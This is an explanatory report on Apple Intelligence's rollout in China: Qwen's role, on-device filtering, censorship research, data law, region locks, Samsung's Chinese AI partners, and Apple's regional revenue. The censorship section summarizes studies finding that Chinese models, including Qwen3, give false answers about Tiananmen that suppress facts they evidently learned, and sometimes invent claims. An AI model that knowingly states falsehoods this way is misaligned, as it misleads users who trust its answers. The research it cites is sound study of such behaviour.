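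It is still unclear which Qwen model would answer users' questions. An unnamed source told 爱范儿 that the service uses several Qwen models and that Alibaba will update them over time. If so, Alibaba could send easy questions to a small, cheap model and replace any of the models without waiting for an iOS update.

### Which company does what

Neither Apple nor Alibaba has published a full account of how the work is divided. The table combines the October announcements with 爱范儿's reporting and tests. "Announced" means that Apple or Alibaba described the arrangement, and "reported" means that the information comes from the press.

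| Feature | What does the work | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up in Photos | Apple's on-device model | Reported |
| Live Translation | Apple's on-device model, with a language pack of about 2 GB | Reported |
| Rewriting and proofreading | Apple's models, with at least basic polishing on the phone | Apple's role announced, location reported |
| Summaries of text, email, notifications and recordings | Apple's models | Apple's role announced, location not established |
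| Genmoji and suggested replies | Apple's models | Apple's role announced, location not established |
| Siri: phone settings and simple questions | Siri without Qwen | Reported from a test |
| Siri: broader questions, photos and documents | Qwen, with permission | Announced |
| Compose with Qwen | Qwen for text, possibly Tongyi Wanxiang for images | Qwen announced, image model not established |
| Visual Intelligence: "Ask" | Qwen | Announced |
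| Visual Intelligence: "Search" | Baidu by default | Reported from a test |
| Visual Intelligence: "Translate" | Unknown | Not established |

The rows that list Apple's models without a location are based on Apple's general statement that its own models power Apple Intelligence. They are probably right, since Apple and Alibaba put Qwen's name on the features that use it, but Apple hasn't confirmed this for each feature.

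The table also resolves most of the uncertainty about Baidu's role. In the first test version, Baidu provides image search, which lets the user photograph an object and get similar pictures from the web. Google's image search does this elsewhere. Baidu's role is much smaller than in 2024, when it was reportedly the main partner.

Baidu isn't the only search option in the menu. 爱范儿 found that the shopping app Dewu also appeared there once installed, and returned similar products that Dewu sells. An app called Guitar Wiz appeared too, for looking up guitar chords. The site concluded that Apple probably lets any developer connect an app to the menu.

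### Does Private Cloud Compute operate in China?

It isn't established whether the Chinese version uses Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own server system.

MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) makes the most direct claim, that cloud requests go through local Chinese servers and not through Private Cloud Compute, but it cites no source. It may be describing only requests to Qwen, which would bypass Private Cloud Compute in any country, as requests to ChatGPT do.

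爱范儿's less direct but more useful account describes the Chinese version as two layers, with Apple's model on the phone, Qwen in the cloud and no Apple server in between. The July registration also described Apple's service as on-device. Together, these sources suggest that the first release does not use Private Cloud Compute.

Summaries are the main reason for doubt. Outside China, the Summarize command uses Apple's servers, so in China either Apple has moved that work onto the phone or a server is doing it. A model with 3 billion parameters can summarize an email, but summarizing a report of several thousand words is harder.

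Anyone with the test version could check whether the phone generates summaries itself by switching on airplane mode and asking for one. If a summary appears, it does. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the software might require a connection for some other reason.

### What is missing

The largest omission is Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that can use what is on the screen, search the user's messages, emails and photos for context, and carry out tasks across several apps. Siri in the Chinese release has the newer appearance, with a glow around the edge of the screen, but none of those abilities. The separate Siri app is also missing, according to 凤凰网, citing MacRumors.

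Apple also left out the other features it presented in June 2026. Its support pages list several smaller features as part of the new generation, such as searching home security camera recordings and getting detailed image descriptions through VoiceOver, the screen reader for blind users. If Apple applies the exclusion strictly, people in China won't get these either.

China doesn't have the new assistant, Siri AI. Hüber notes in *Qwen-Chatbot* that the European Union doesn't have it for now either, and describes the Chinese release as a selection of earlier features. Apple maintains an older version of Writing Tools for people without Siri AI's writing support, so it didn't have to make a reduced product just for China.

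The gap may be more noticeable in China, though, because local phone makers have moved on to assistants that carry out tasks. Honor's assistant can work through more than a hundred steps, according to National Business Daily's *牵手阿里千问，苹果智能即将登陆中国市场* (2026). 极果 observed that Siri can't complete a task across several apps in Apple's first Chinese release.

Image Playground, Apple's image generator, is also missing. Chinese users get Genmoji, but apparently the older of its two versions. Bloomberg's October report, as ChinaTechNews relayed it, said that "the newer version of Genmoji" would be absent. Apple then announced Genmoji for China, and 爱范儿 made some emoji with it in the first test version. The existence of two versions explains why some coverage before the announcement listed Genmoji as missing.

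### Backbone, brain or add-on

Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Xinhua that a leading global hardware maker had for the first time used a Chinese model as its "primary system-level AI backbone" in the Chinese market. The Next Web has portrayed Qwen as an outsourced "brain", and 爱范儿 calls it an external brain for Siri. A more modest description is that Qwen is an optional add-on that fills the role ChatGPT has elsewhere.

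If Alibaba's service failed for a day, Clean Up, Live Translation, proofreading and Baidu's image search should all keep working. Users would lose Compose with Qwen, Ask Qwen and Siri's answers to harder questions, but anyone who had never switched Qwen on would notice no change. Most of the features depend on Apple's models and would stop working if those failed, so it is hard to call Qwen the backbone of the system.

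Wang Zhiyuan, a commentator writing on 凤凰网, noticed that the name "Compose with Qwen" follows the pattern of "Compose with ChatGPT". He took this as a sign that Apple had kept the feature and replaced ChatGPT with a Chinese model.

Wang Xiaojie is right that Qwen works at the system level. People can use it from Siri or a text field without opening Alibaba's app, which gives it an advantage over ordinary apps. But the words "primary" and "backbone" overstate its role.

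Two unknowns could make the description more accurate. The first is whether Private Cloud Compute operates in China. If it doesn't, Qwen is the only model in the system larger than the small one on the phone. ChatGPT never handled that much of the work, because Apple already had a larger model on its own servers. The second is whether Apple built its own Chinese model on Qwen's weights. If it did, the built-in features would use Alibaba's technology too.

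"Brain" is a somewhat better description of Qwen if it means Siri's brain, not the whole phone's, because Qwen supplies the knowledge for difficult questions. But Siri still interprets the request, determines whether to offer Qwen and controls the phone, and Qwen hasn't made Siri better at any of these tasks. Qwen can write a travel plan, but the announced features don't let it add the plan to a calendar.

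The evidence best fits the description of Qwen as an add-on. But that description understates how much Chinese users may depend on Qwen, since they don't have Siri AI and probably don't have Apple's larger server models.

### The first test version in use

Developers in China could turn on Apple Intelligence after installing the iOS 27.3 beta, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026). 爱范儿 published the most detailed hands-on account in the early hours of 5 November. DoNews relayed another by APPSO, which tested an iPhone 16 Pro. Both accounts are based on Beta 1, and they aren't fully independent because APPSO belongs to the same company as 爱范儿.

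The update was 12 GB. Photo search, memory movies and notification summaries didn't work straight away because they need an index of what is on the phone. 爱范儿 said the index could take a day or two to build, so the site couldn't judge these features properly on the first night.

Siri handled simple questions and direct instructions about settings. It had trouble with indirect phrasing and couldn't carry out two tasks given in one sentence. The testers wrote that it controlled the phone just as it had before.

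The testers then asked for a four-day itinerary for Jiuzhaigou, a national park in Sichuan, and Siri offered to pass the request to Qwen. The answer came quickly but gave only brief suggestions for where to stay and what to see. The testers thought it was much worse than what the Qwen app gives when asked directly.

This is the most interesting result of the test, because the app and the integration both come from Alibaba. Alibaba may be using a smaller model for Siri, or it may have instructed the model to keep its answers short to fit a small window. The result also comes from a single question asked on the first day of a beta. But if the difference persists, people who already have the Qwen app will have little reason to ask Siri instead.

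Live Translation did best, with a delay of under a second in spoken conversation. The testers found it accurate enough for them to talk comfortably with a foreigner.

Clean Up neatly removed distant objects with clear outlines when the background was plain, and the photo file shrank by only about 0.2 MB. But on a picture with a large area of grass and cobblestones, it left a blurred patch that didn't match its surroundings.

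The testers tried Writing Tools on an impatient message asking why a proposal due on Friday still hadn't arrived on Monday. Even in the "friendly" setting, the rewrite sounded stiff. They rated the summaries about the same as most chatbots'. They were happier with the convenience, since the tools worked wherever they could type, including in WeChat and the workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk.

APPSO's phone got noticeably hot at room temperature, especially when the testers used several AI features in a row, and the Photos app occasionally crashed. Faults like these are common in a first beta. The stiff rewriting may be harder to fix, because it depends on how well Apple's model writes Chinese.

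Neither account reports a test of Siri with a PDF or a comparison with the international version on the same tasks. They show that the features existed and roughly how they behaved, but a few tries per feature can't establish how often each one succeeds.

### The release in December

Apple issued Beta 3 on 1 December, two weeks after the previous beta, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). The release candidate, the version Apple intends to publish unless someone finds a serious problem, followed in the early hours of 8 December, Beijing time.

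Hardy (2026), in *Here’s when Apple will launch iOS 27.3*, described the final version as "just days away". Based on Apple's usual pattern, 快科技 (2026) expected it in the week beginning 14 December, in *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁*. The article's feature list still included Genmoji and the three links to Qwen, and excluded Siri AI. As of 8 December, Apple had not released iOS 27.3 to the public.

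## Censorship and user data in the Chinese version

Apple and Alibaba each have to keep forbidden content out of what their AI writes in China. They can filter at three points, and a request to Qwen could pass through all of them.

A developer can censor a model by leaving material out of the training data, then teaching it to refuse certain questions or answer them in an approved way. This changes the model's weights, so the censorship works offline and remains in downloaded copies. Censoring a new subject usually requires more training.

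A separate program on the phone can compare the prompt or the answer with a list of keywords, or use a small classifier to look for forbidden subjects. The company can update a keyword list overnight. But a keyword filter can't take context into account, so it treats a student's history notes the same as a protest slogan if both contain a listed keyword.

Alibaba can screen a question on its servers before Qwen reads it, and screen the answer before sending it. Its cloud documentation for developers lists an error for input or output that "may contain inappropriate content". DeepSeek's app appeared to use a similar check in January 2025, when users saw it begin answering political questions and then replace the text with an apology.

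People who use Qwen through Siri see the combined effects of training and other steps, and usually can't tell which step caused a refusal. Researchers can isolate the effects of training by downloading Qwen's weights.

### The filter on Apple's own model

According to BGR, Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Apple would keep its own on-device models in China and add a layer from Alibaba on top to censor material the government objects to. Neither company is known to have confirmed this.

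The safety mechanism in August's test version of iOS 27 is some evidence for this, because it fits the description of the keyword-checking module that the national standard requires for on-device models. However, the code doesn't include the name of the local company that supplies the mechanism, and TechNode doesn't describe it as a content filter.

MacDailyNews said in December that iPhones with model numbers ending in CH/A, the mainland-China models, download the mechanism "for content filtering". It gave no source. The purpose is a reasonable inference, but the mechanism may not be limited to CH/A phones, because some phones bought abroad also get the Chinese version and would presumably need the same filter.

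The code also indicates that requests stay on the phone and aren't sent to Apple or the local company. Apple would collect some information anonymously and share it in aggregate, though TechNode doesn't report what Apple would collect or who would receive it. The information might be only error counts. If it included how often the filter blocked each subject, the totals would reveal what people write about without identifying anyone.

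Apple's support page refers to "regulatory requirements" in China but doesn't mention filtering. The published hands-on tests don't show whether political content is filtered, because 爱范儿 tried a holiday itinerary and an impatient work message, not politically sensitive text. As of early December, the public evidence for the filter consists of an unconfirmed news report, strings in test software and a standard that calls for such a filter.

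### How Chinese models answer political questions

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models, none of them Qwen, and several American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused to answer about 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent.

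The Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but even in English they refused more often than the American models. This suggests that the refusals result from developers' deliberate choices as well as from the censored Chinese text the models learned from.

When the Chinese models did answer, they were more likely to leave out important facts, dispute the premise of the question or invent something. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an answer like that is censorship or an ordinary mistake.

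The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, looked for slant instead of refusals. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models used for comparison. The US government is competing with China over AI, so the center's choice of narratives deserves some caution. The center later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found heavy censorship in Chinese and much less in English.

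Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied the open-weight Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. The models often made false statements about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. They occasionally answered the same questions correctly, so they had evidently learned the facts and then learned to suppress them. The researchers got more truthful answers by changing how they prompted or trained the models, but no technique removed all the false ones.

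None of these studies tested the version on iPhones. Alibaba reportedly uses several Qwen models for the Apple service and will keep updating them. Its servers may also add filters that the downloadable models lack. I expect the iPhone version to be at least as restrictive in Chinese as the open Qwen3 models, because it is a registered service for the public in China. Owners can also set a Chinese iPhone to English, and how the service behaves in English is harder to predict.

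### When the text is the user's own

Qwen's refusals affect questions people choose to put to a chatbot, but a filter on Apple's built-in features could affect messages they have already written or received. The test version summarizes and translates messages and picks out priority emails, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026).

Suppose a colleague abroad sends five messages in English, one of which mentions a banned book. All five should still arrive, because a filter on AI output doesn't stop the messages themselves. What the recipient loses depends on the feature:

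- **Rewriting:** If Writing Tools refuses to polish a reply that names the book, the original text is still there and the user can edit it by hand.
- **Summaries:** The phone could show an error, which would at least prompt the user to read the messages. It could also summarize the other four and omit the fifth, and the user might never notice.
- **Translation:** A block here could do the most harm, because someone who doesn't read English can't fall back on the original. A translation that softened or dropped one sentence would be worse than an error message.

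This is conjecture about how a filter might behave. There are no known documented cases of a summary, rewrite or translation being blocked or altered in the Chinese test versions.

A censorship feature in Apple's older products interfered with private messages, even for someone outside mainland China. In 2018 the security researcher Patrick Wardle traced crashes on an iPhone to the code that hides Taiwan's flag emoji on phones with their region set to China. A bug in that code, which Apple later fixed, made apps crash when a message containing the flag arrived.

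Apple also screens the text that customers want engraved on its products. *Engrave Danger* (Knockel and Ruan, 2021), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found 1,045 keyword rules for mainland China and 170 for the United States. The Chinese list included ten people surnamed Zhang, and the researchers mostly couldn't establish why they mattered. They suspected that Apple had copied parts of the list from elsewhere without fully understanding them. Engravings are less private than messages, but the example shows how a keyword list can catch harmless text.

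Apple's toolkit for app developers includes a more permissive safety setting for features that transform text rather than generate it, such as summarizing an article that contains sensitive material. It is unclear whether the Chinese filter makes a similar distinction. The official content tests measure answers to questions, so they wouldn't show how often a filter interferes with ordinary messages.

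### Where the data goes

According to 爱范儿, Apple says it neither stores nor has access to the personal data that its on-device features use in China. Image searches and requests to Qwen work differently.

| What the user does | What leaves the phone | Who receives it | What is known about storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Clean Up or Live Translation | None of the content, by Apple's account | Nobody | The content stays on the phone |
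| Summarizes a long text | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Sends a request to Qwen | The question and any photo or document with it | Alibaba | No announced retention period |
| Taps "Search" in Visual Intelligence | The camera image | Baidu by default, or an app the user selects | No announced retention period |

Alibaba presumably processes Qwen requests in mainland China, though MacDailyNews gave no source when it reported this.

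Qwen requires users to sign in, which links each request to an account. Requests made with a Qwen account appear in the Qwen app's history, so Alibaba must be keeping them for some time. These accounts are typically tied to a phone number, which Chinese operators register against identity documents.

Signing in with an Apple Account and a hidden email address still gives Alibaba a stable identifier, so the company could link a user's requests without knowing who they are. Alibaba might also learn the user's identity from the requests, for instance from an uploaded contract with the user's name on it.

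In *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China*, Lovejoy took the sign-in requirement as a clue that Apple's usual privacy protections wouldn't apply. He also thought China requires local models partly so the government can monitor their use. He was writing in August, when Apple's short-lived setup guide mentioned only Qwen accounts. He assumed the guide covered Siri AI, which isn't available in China.

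Lovejoy was right that the requirement weakens privacy, though it isn't evidence of monitoring. People can use ChatGPT without an account, but Apple and Alibaba have announced no similar option for Qwen.

### What Alibaba's promise leaves out

Apple's August guide barred Alibaba from using submitted material to train or improve its models, MacRumors reported. Alibaba's October promise, as Xinhua relayed it, was slightly narrower, saying only that it wouldn't train on requests or responses. That doesn't clearly rule out employees reading failed requests to decide what to fix, which "improve" could also cover.

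Xinhua's account of the promise doesn't cover how long Alibaba keeps requests, who inside the company can read them, or what it does when the authorities ask for them. Even if a company doesn't train a model on a conversation, it can still keep it for years and give it to the police.

Chinese law limits what companies may keep. Under Article 11 of the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules for generative AI, providers may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully retain input that identifies a user. People can also ask for their data to be corrected or deleted. But other provisions give the state ways to obtain data:

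- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.
- The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. They must also keep network logs for at least six months, though a log need not contain the text of a request.
- Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when those agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. The agencies must go through "strict" approval procedures, but the article doesn't require a judge's approval.
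- Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires an AI provider that discovers illegal use of its service to act against the user, keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

The last rule is the most specific to chatbots, because it requires the provider to report illegal use without being asked. In China, illegal use can include political speech. The laws establish what the state can demand, but there are no public figures on how often Alibaba reports Qwen users or hands over their requests.

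American authorities can also demand data from OpenAI, usually through a court. Private Cloud Compute may be a more useful comparison, since Apple says it keeps no text there that it could hand over. Alibaba hasn't claimed that the Qwen service works this way.

### Which phones get the Chinese version

Published accounts of the region lock seem to conflict, mainly because some describe only part of the rule. BGR wrote in 2025 that people who bought a device overseas would keep the original version, while MacDailyNews wrote that CH/A phones stay locked to the Chinese version abroad. Both can be true, but BGR's statement has exceptions.

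According to its support page, Apple used two tests to block the features before launch: where the device was bought, and its location combined with the account region. Alibaba later gave the same two tests for Qwen. The table applies them, along with 爱范儿's addition for phones that aren't signed in.

| Phone | Apple Account region | Location | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in mainland China | Any | Anywhere | Chinese |
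| Bought elsewhere | Mainland China | Mainland China | Chinese |
| Bought elsewhere | Not signed in | Mainland China | Chinese, according to 爱范儿 |
| Bought elsewhere | Another region | Mainland China | International |
| Bought elsewhere | Mainland China | Abroad | Sources conflict |

In the last case, Apple's rule implies that the international version should return once the phone leaves China. But 爱范儿 reported that anyone subject to the Chinese version keeps it when travelling. The site may have meant phones bought in China. Apple's rule is the better guide for now, but it describes the period before launch, so the finished software still needs testing.

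The evidence is more consistent for phones bought in China. In 2025, 9to5Mac described a reader who had bought an iPhone in China and still couldn't get Apple Intelligence after leaving the country, even by changing the phone's settings.

"Bought in China" probably means the Chinese model, wherever it was sold. A customer wrote on Apple's forum, in *Apple Intelligence availability on iPhone 16 Pro Max (Model CH)*, that a Chinese model bought in Dubai lacked the features even when its language and region were set to the United States. This is only one complaint, but a phone can detect its model more easily than where it was sold. Someone buying a second-hand iPhone abroad may therefore want to check whether the model number ends in CH/A.

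Because of the lock, someone who emigrates from China can't switch from the Chinese version by opening a foreign Apple Account on the same phone. If the filter is part of that version, then presumably it still applies abroad and Siri still uses Qwen. A Shanghai resident with an iPhone from Hong Kong can apparently get the international version by using an account from another region.

### The companies' defence and their critics

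Apple and Alibaba defend the arrangement mainly by pointing to privacy and user choice. Apple says it can't see what people do with the on-device features. Both companies stress that Qwen is optional, and Alibaba says users choose what to share. These protections are real, at least for anyone who leaves Qwen off.

Neither Apple nor Alibaba is known to have defended the censorship or explained how the filtering works. Apple has long said that it must follow local law even where it disagrees, and Tim Cook argued in 2017 that a company has more influence by taking part in a market than by criticizing it from outside.

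That defence is stronger for Qwen than for Apple's own features, because Apple had no uncensored chatbot to choose in China. Before Apple Intelligence, iPhones displayed emails and messages without an AI summarising them. If a filter now omits or alters part of their text, Apple will have introduced censorship where its Chinese customers didn't have it before. Apple could reduce the harm by showing a notice whenever this happens, so that people know to read the original.

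## How Samsung and other foreign phone makers handle AI in China

Samsung brought its AI features, called Galaxy AI, to mainland China in January 2024, nine months before Apple Intelligence launched anywhere. Samsung had the same problem as Apple. Galaxy AI uses Google's Gemini models outside China, but China blocks Google, so Samsung gave Google's part of the work to Baidu.

### From the Galaxy S24 to the S26

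Baidu announced its deal with Samsung on 26 January 2024, when the Galaxy S24 reached China. Deng wrote in the South China Morning Post that Samsung's China arm had made the deal with Baidu AI Cloud, which sells computing and AI to other companies. Baidu's Ernie model would translate phone calls, summarize text and format notes, according to TechNode (2024). Baidu would also run the servers behind Circle to Search, which looks up whatever the user circles on the screen. Bloomberg reported in *Samsung to Integrate Baidu’s Ernie AI in Latest Galaxy Phones* that Google handles that feature in other markets.

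Samsung says its research institute in China worked with Baidu and also with Meitu, a photo-editing company with an image model called MiracleVision. Meitu presumably helped with image features, but it is unclear which ones or whether it still supplies any.

Samsung launched the Galaxy S25 in China on 11 February 2025, the same day The Information reported that Apple had picked Alibaba. Owners could drag a picture or document into a chat with Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant, and ask several questions about it. Bixby could also work across apps, for example by navigating to the restaurant where the user was meeting friends, according to 环球网's *三星Galaxy S25系列中国发布,以AI技术开启智能新体验* (2025). China Daily (2025) described the phone as part of a wider effort to work with Chinese companies, including China Telecom for satellite messages and calls.

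The gap between the Chinese and international phones grew with the S26, which Samsung unveiled on 25 February 2026. Outside China, owners can choose between Bixby, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity, according to Lee's *Choose the AI You Want* (2026). *三星 Galaxy S26 系列发布* (天天值得买, 2026) describes how Gemini can order a taxi by opening the taxi app in a virtual window and working through the steps, handing control back when the user has to make a choice.

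Chinese Galaxy owners don't get Gemini, but Bixby can reportedly book a taxi for them too. The source is a promotional article, 今报在线's *推动AI功能普及 三星Galaxy手机全面赋能用户工作与生活* (2026), so it is evidence of what Samsung advertises, not of how well the feature works. Even so, Samsung was advertising an assistant in China that acts across apps six months before Apple's planned release of a version of Siri that can't do this.

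### Who supplies what on the phones of 2026

Baidu seems to have remained a Samsung partner. In July 2026 an unnamed insider told the STAR Market Daily that Baidu AI Cloud was an important partner for Galaxy AI on flagship phones from the S24 to the S26 (*三星端侧模型通过人工智能服务备案百度智能云为合作方*, 2026).

A second major supplier, ModelBest (面壁智能), appeared the same month. The Beijing startup grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University and makes small models called MiniCPM that run on phones and in cars. On 15 July, 第一财经's *面壁智能与三星达成合作，MiniCPM系列端侧模型将搭载于三星手机上市* (2026) relayed a report that Samsung would install these models on several flagship phones. Cheng described the deal about a week later in *ModelBest’s on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones*, when ModelBest's exact role was still undisclosed.

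*大模型上手机，三星为何选中面壁智能？* (郝, 2026) gives the most detailed account, listing nine uses for two MiniCPM models in the Chinese version of Galaxy AI. The article reads like advertising for ModelBest, but its list is specific. The table combines this list with the reports about Baidu.

| Feature in China | Supplier | Phones | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle to Search: results | Baidu | S24 to S26 | Baidu's statement in 2024, unnamed insider in 2026 |
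| Note assistant | Baidu's Ernie | S24 to S26 | Unnamed insider |
| Bixby: reading documents and AI search | Baidu | Among the S24 to S26 generations | Unnamed insider |
| Summaries of calls and recordings, suggested text replies, spoken replies, health advice, daily briefings | MiniCPM text model, 1.2 billion parameters | From the Z Fold8 | 郝 |
| Photo search, image descriptions, part of Circle to Search | MiniCPM multimodal model, 1.6 billion parameters | From the Z Fold8 | 郝 |

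Circle to Search appears twice, probably because it involves two tasks. A small model on the phone can identify what the user has circled, but it can't search the web, so Baidu or another search company has to provide the results. No source confirms that Samsung divides the feature this way on the Z Fold8.

The two MiniCPM models have 2.8 billion parameters in total, close to the 3 billion in Apple's standard on-device model. If Samsung stores them at 4 bits per parameter, they take up about 0.6 and 0.8 GB, and the phone doesn't need to load both at once. Apple built one general model and trained adapters for particular features, whereas Samsung apparently uses one model for text and another for tasks that involve images.

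Samsung presented the Z Fold8 in London on 22 July. 凤凰网科技's *面壁智能端侧大模型首入三星旗舰产品线 Galaxy Z Fold8系列首搭* (2026) described the phone's use of MiniCPM as the first time a Chinese on-device model had entered a leading international phone maker's global flagship line. That makes the deal sound larger than it is, because 郝 describes MiniCPM as part of Samsung's localization for China, and there is no evidence that a Z Fold8 sold in London uses it.

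### Samsung's own registration

Samsung has its own CAC registration, under the name 盖乐世AI, and doesn't rely only on its partners'. It was on the July 2026 list with Apple, and MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) counts Samsung itself among the registered providers. ModelBest isn't one of them, although 郝 writes as if it were on the list.

But by then Samsung had offered Galaxy AI in China for two and a half years. It probably used the simpler local procedure for products built on a registered model, because the regulator had already cleared Ernie. Neither company is known to have explained the legal arrangement.

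Samsung may have needed its own registration because it was moving AI work onto the phone. Ernie summarizes calls on Baidu's servers, where Baidu controls the model and can correct it, while MiniCPM summarizes them on the Z Fold8 itself, as part of a product that Samsung sells and updates. The CAC published the registration a week before Samsung presented the phone, which fits this explanation. However, Caixin noted that the July list was the first of its kind, so the regulator may just have started asking every phone maker to register.

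If Galaxy AI in China runs only on other companies' models, Reuters was right that Apple would be the first foreign company approved to offer its own model there. MiniCPM's role makes this more likely, but Galaxy AI in China may also include a model that Samsung trained.

Customers may be able to check some of this themselves. Products with generative AI must display their registration details in the interface, according to 手机之家's *网信部门公示7款手机端侧生成式人工智能备案，三星盖乐世AI上榜* (2026). If a Galaxy phone lists Baidu's number beside Samsung's, that would confirm that Baidu still supplies a model, not just search results.

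### Apple and Samsung side by side

| | Apple | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in China | Planned for December 2026 | January 2024 |
| Chinese partners | Alibaba, with Baidu for image search | Baidu since 2024, Meitu in 2024, ModelBest since July 2026 |
| Own registration | Yes, July 2026 | Yes, July 2026 |
| Own model in China | Yes, reportedly trained with Alibaba's support | Not established, some on-device work reportedly uses MiniCPM |
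| Cloud model | Alibaba's Qwen | Baidu's Ernie |
| User choice | Qwen is optional and Siri asks before sending a request | Not established in China. Abroad, users choose between Bixby, Gemini and Perplexity |
| Missing compared with other markets | Siri AI, Image Playground, the newer Genmoji and ChatGPT | Gemini, including its task automation, and Perplexity |

Apple's Chinese customers lack a generation of Apple's own software, while Samsung's mainly lack services from other companies, for which Samsung has found partial substitutes. Apple has been clearer about when a phone sends a request to a partner, at least in what it has published about Qwen.

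### Why Samsung launched so much earlier

Samsung's lead will be almost three years if Apple keeps to its December date. Apple had not released the features anywhere for the first nine months of that period, so only the remaining gap of a little over two years needs explaining.

The most convincing explanation is that Samsung's partners already had finished services. Circle to Search already depended on an outside company's servers, and Baidu ran a search engine and had an approved chatbot, so Samsung could replace Google with Baidu by changing which company the phone contacted. The Chinese version was ready within days of the international launch, which suggests that the two companies had prepared it in advance and that no long regulatory review delayed it.

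Apple could have done the same for the part of its system that uses ChatGPT. But Writing Tools, notification summaries and Clean Up depend on models that Apple built into the operating system, and replacing those models with a Chinese chatbot would have taken much more work.

Samsung's president, Roh Tae-moon, has said the company is open to working with OpenAI and others because people increasingly use more than one AI service, according to 青山 (2026), in *三星发力AI战略,或与多家AI公司建立合作*. Samsung's use of Baidu and ModelBest in China looks much like its use of Google and Perplexity elsewhere. Using several suppliers also lets Samsung add one feature at a time, so trouble with one partner need not delay the other features.

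Apple's insistence on its own model explains only some of the delay. In 2024 Apple was reportedly paying to adapt Baidu's Ernie, which Samsung already offered on its phones, so Apple was willing to use a partner's technology until it and Baidu ran into trouble over quality and data.

Apple seems to have insisted more on control than on training the model itself. Samsung's terms with Baidu aren't public, so it is unclear whether Samsung got the data protections Apple wanted or accepted weaker ones. Samsung may also have tolerated answers that Apple wouldn't. When Apple chose to train a model for China, it also took on a longer approval process.

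Samsung sells few phones in China, so its AI features probably attracted less official attention than Apple's would have. Nobody has produced evidence that the CAC treated the two companies differently for this reason, and the regulator published their registrations on the same day.

Samsung's small share of the Chinese market helps explain why it would accept a partner's terms. With few customers there, it risked little from an imperfect launch, and it had a strong reason to match Huawei, Oppo and Vivo, which were adding AI to their own phones. Ivan Lam of the research firm Counterpoint still doubted that AI alone would bring "immediate changes" in China, according to SCMP's *Samsung-Baidu partnership unlikely to bolster appetite for Galaxy S24 smartphones in China*.

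Timing probably helped Samsung too. It launched a month before Chinese officials issued TC260-003, the forerunner of the current content standard, and more than a year before American tariffs on Chinese goods peaked. The general rules on generative AI already applied, but an early entrant could adapt a working service as officials added requirements, while Apple had to meet those requirements before it could offer anything.

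### Must foreign companies use a Chinese supplier?

Apple and Samsung each have their own registration on the July list, so the common claim that foreign companies must hand their AI in China to a local supplier is wrong about registration. The official notice, as reproduced in 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), uses Apple's service as its example of the seven listed services.

The claim is closer to the truth about the models. Apple sends difficult questions to Qwen, and Samsung uses Ernie in China for tasks it gives to Gemini elsewhere. Neither company is known to offer a large foreign cloud model on its phones in China. The main exception is the on-device model that Apple reportedly trained with Alibaba's help, but it would be a weak exception if Apple started from Qwen's weights.

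Foreign car brands provide some further evidence of the limits on foreign companies. ModelBest expects its in-car assistant, SuperMate, to be in more than 300,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, including cars from SAIC Volkswagen and Mazda, according to Cheng. 郝 names the EZ-60, which Mazda makes with the Chinese carmaker Changan. But Chinese companies share control of these joint ventures, so their choice of a Chinese AI model is weaker evidence than Apple's or Samsung's.

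Phone makers also use suppliers for reasons other than regulation. Cheng lists ByteDance's Doubao as the registered service on phones from Nubia, which is Chinese and faces no restriction on foreign AI. A small phone maker may find it cheaper to buy a model than to train one, and Samsung bought AI from Google in markets where no law required it to. Chinese rules and internet blocking limit which suppliers a foreign company can realistically choose for a cloud service. Apple appears to have found more freedom with AI that runs on the phone itself, though it waited much longer than Samsung to use that freedom.

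## What Apple and Alibaba stand to gain

Apple's sales figures give little support to many commentators' assumption that it was losing customers in China during the two years it had no AI features to offer there. The table shows revenue from Greater China, which for Apple means mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macao. The figures come from Apple's accounts, including its *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*, and, for the latest quarter, from 凤凰网's *苹果新CEO上任后首份财报* (2026).

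| Quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | $18.5 billion | −11% |
| January to March 2025 | $16.0 billion | −2% |
| April to June 2025 | $15.4 billion | +4% |
| July to September 2025 | $14.5 billion | −4% |
| October to December 2025 | $25.5 billion | +38% |
| January to March 2026 | $20.5 billion | +28% |
| April to June 2026 | $18.8 billion | +22% |
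| July to September 2026 | $17.5 billion | +21% |

The first four quarters are weaker evidence for the claim than they seem. In January 2025 Tim Cook said that the iPhone 16 had done better in markets where Apple Intelligence was available than where it wasn't, but he also said that changes in retailers' stock accounted for more than half of the 11 percent fall in Greater China. Apple's sales in the region had already fallen 8 percent in the year to September 2024, before Apple Intelligence was available anywhere and after Huawei had returned to expensive phones with a Chinese-made chip.

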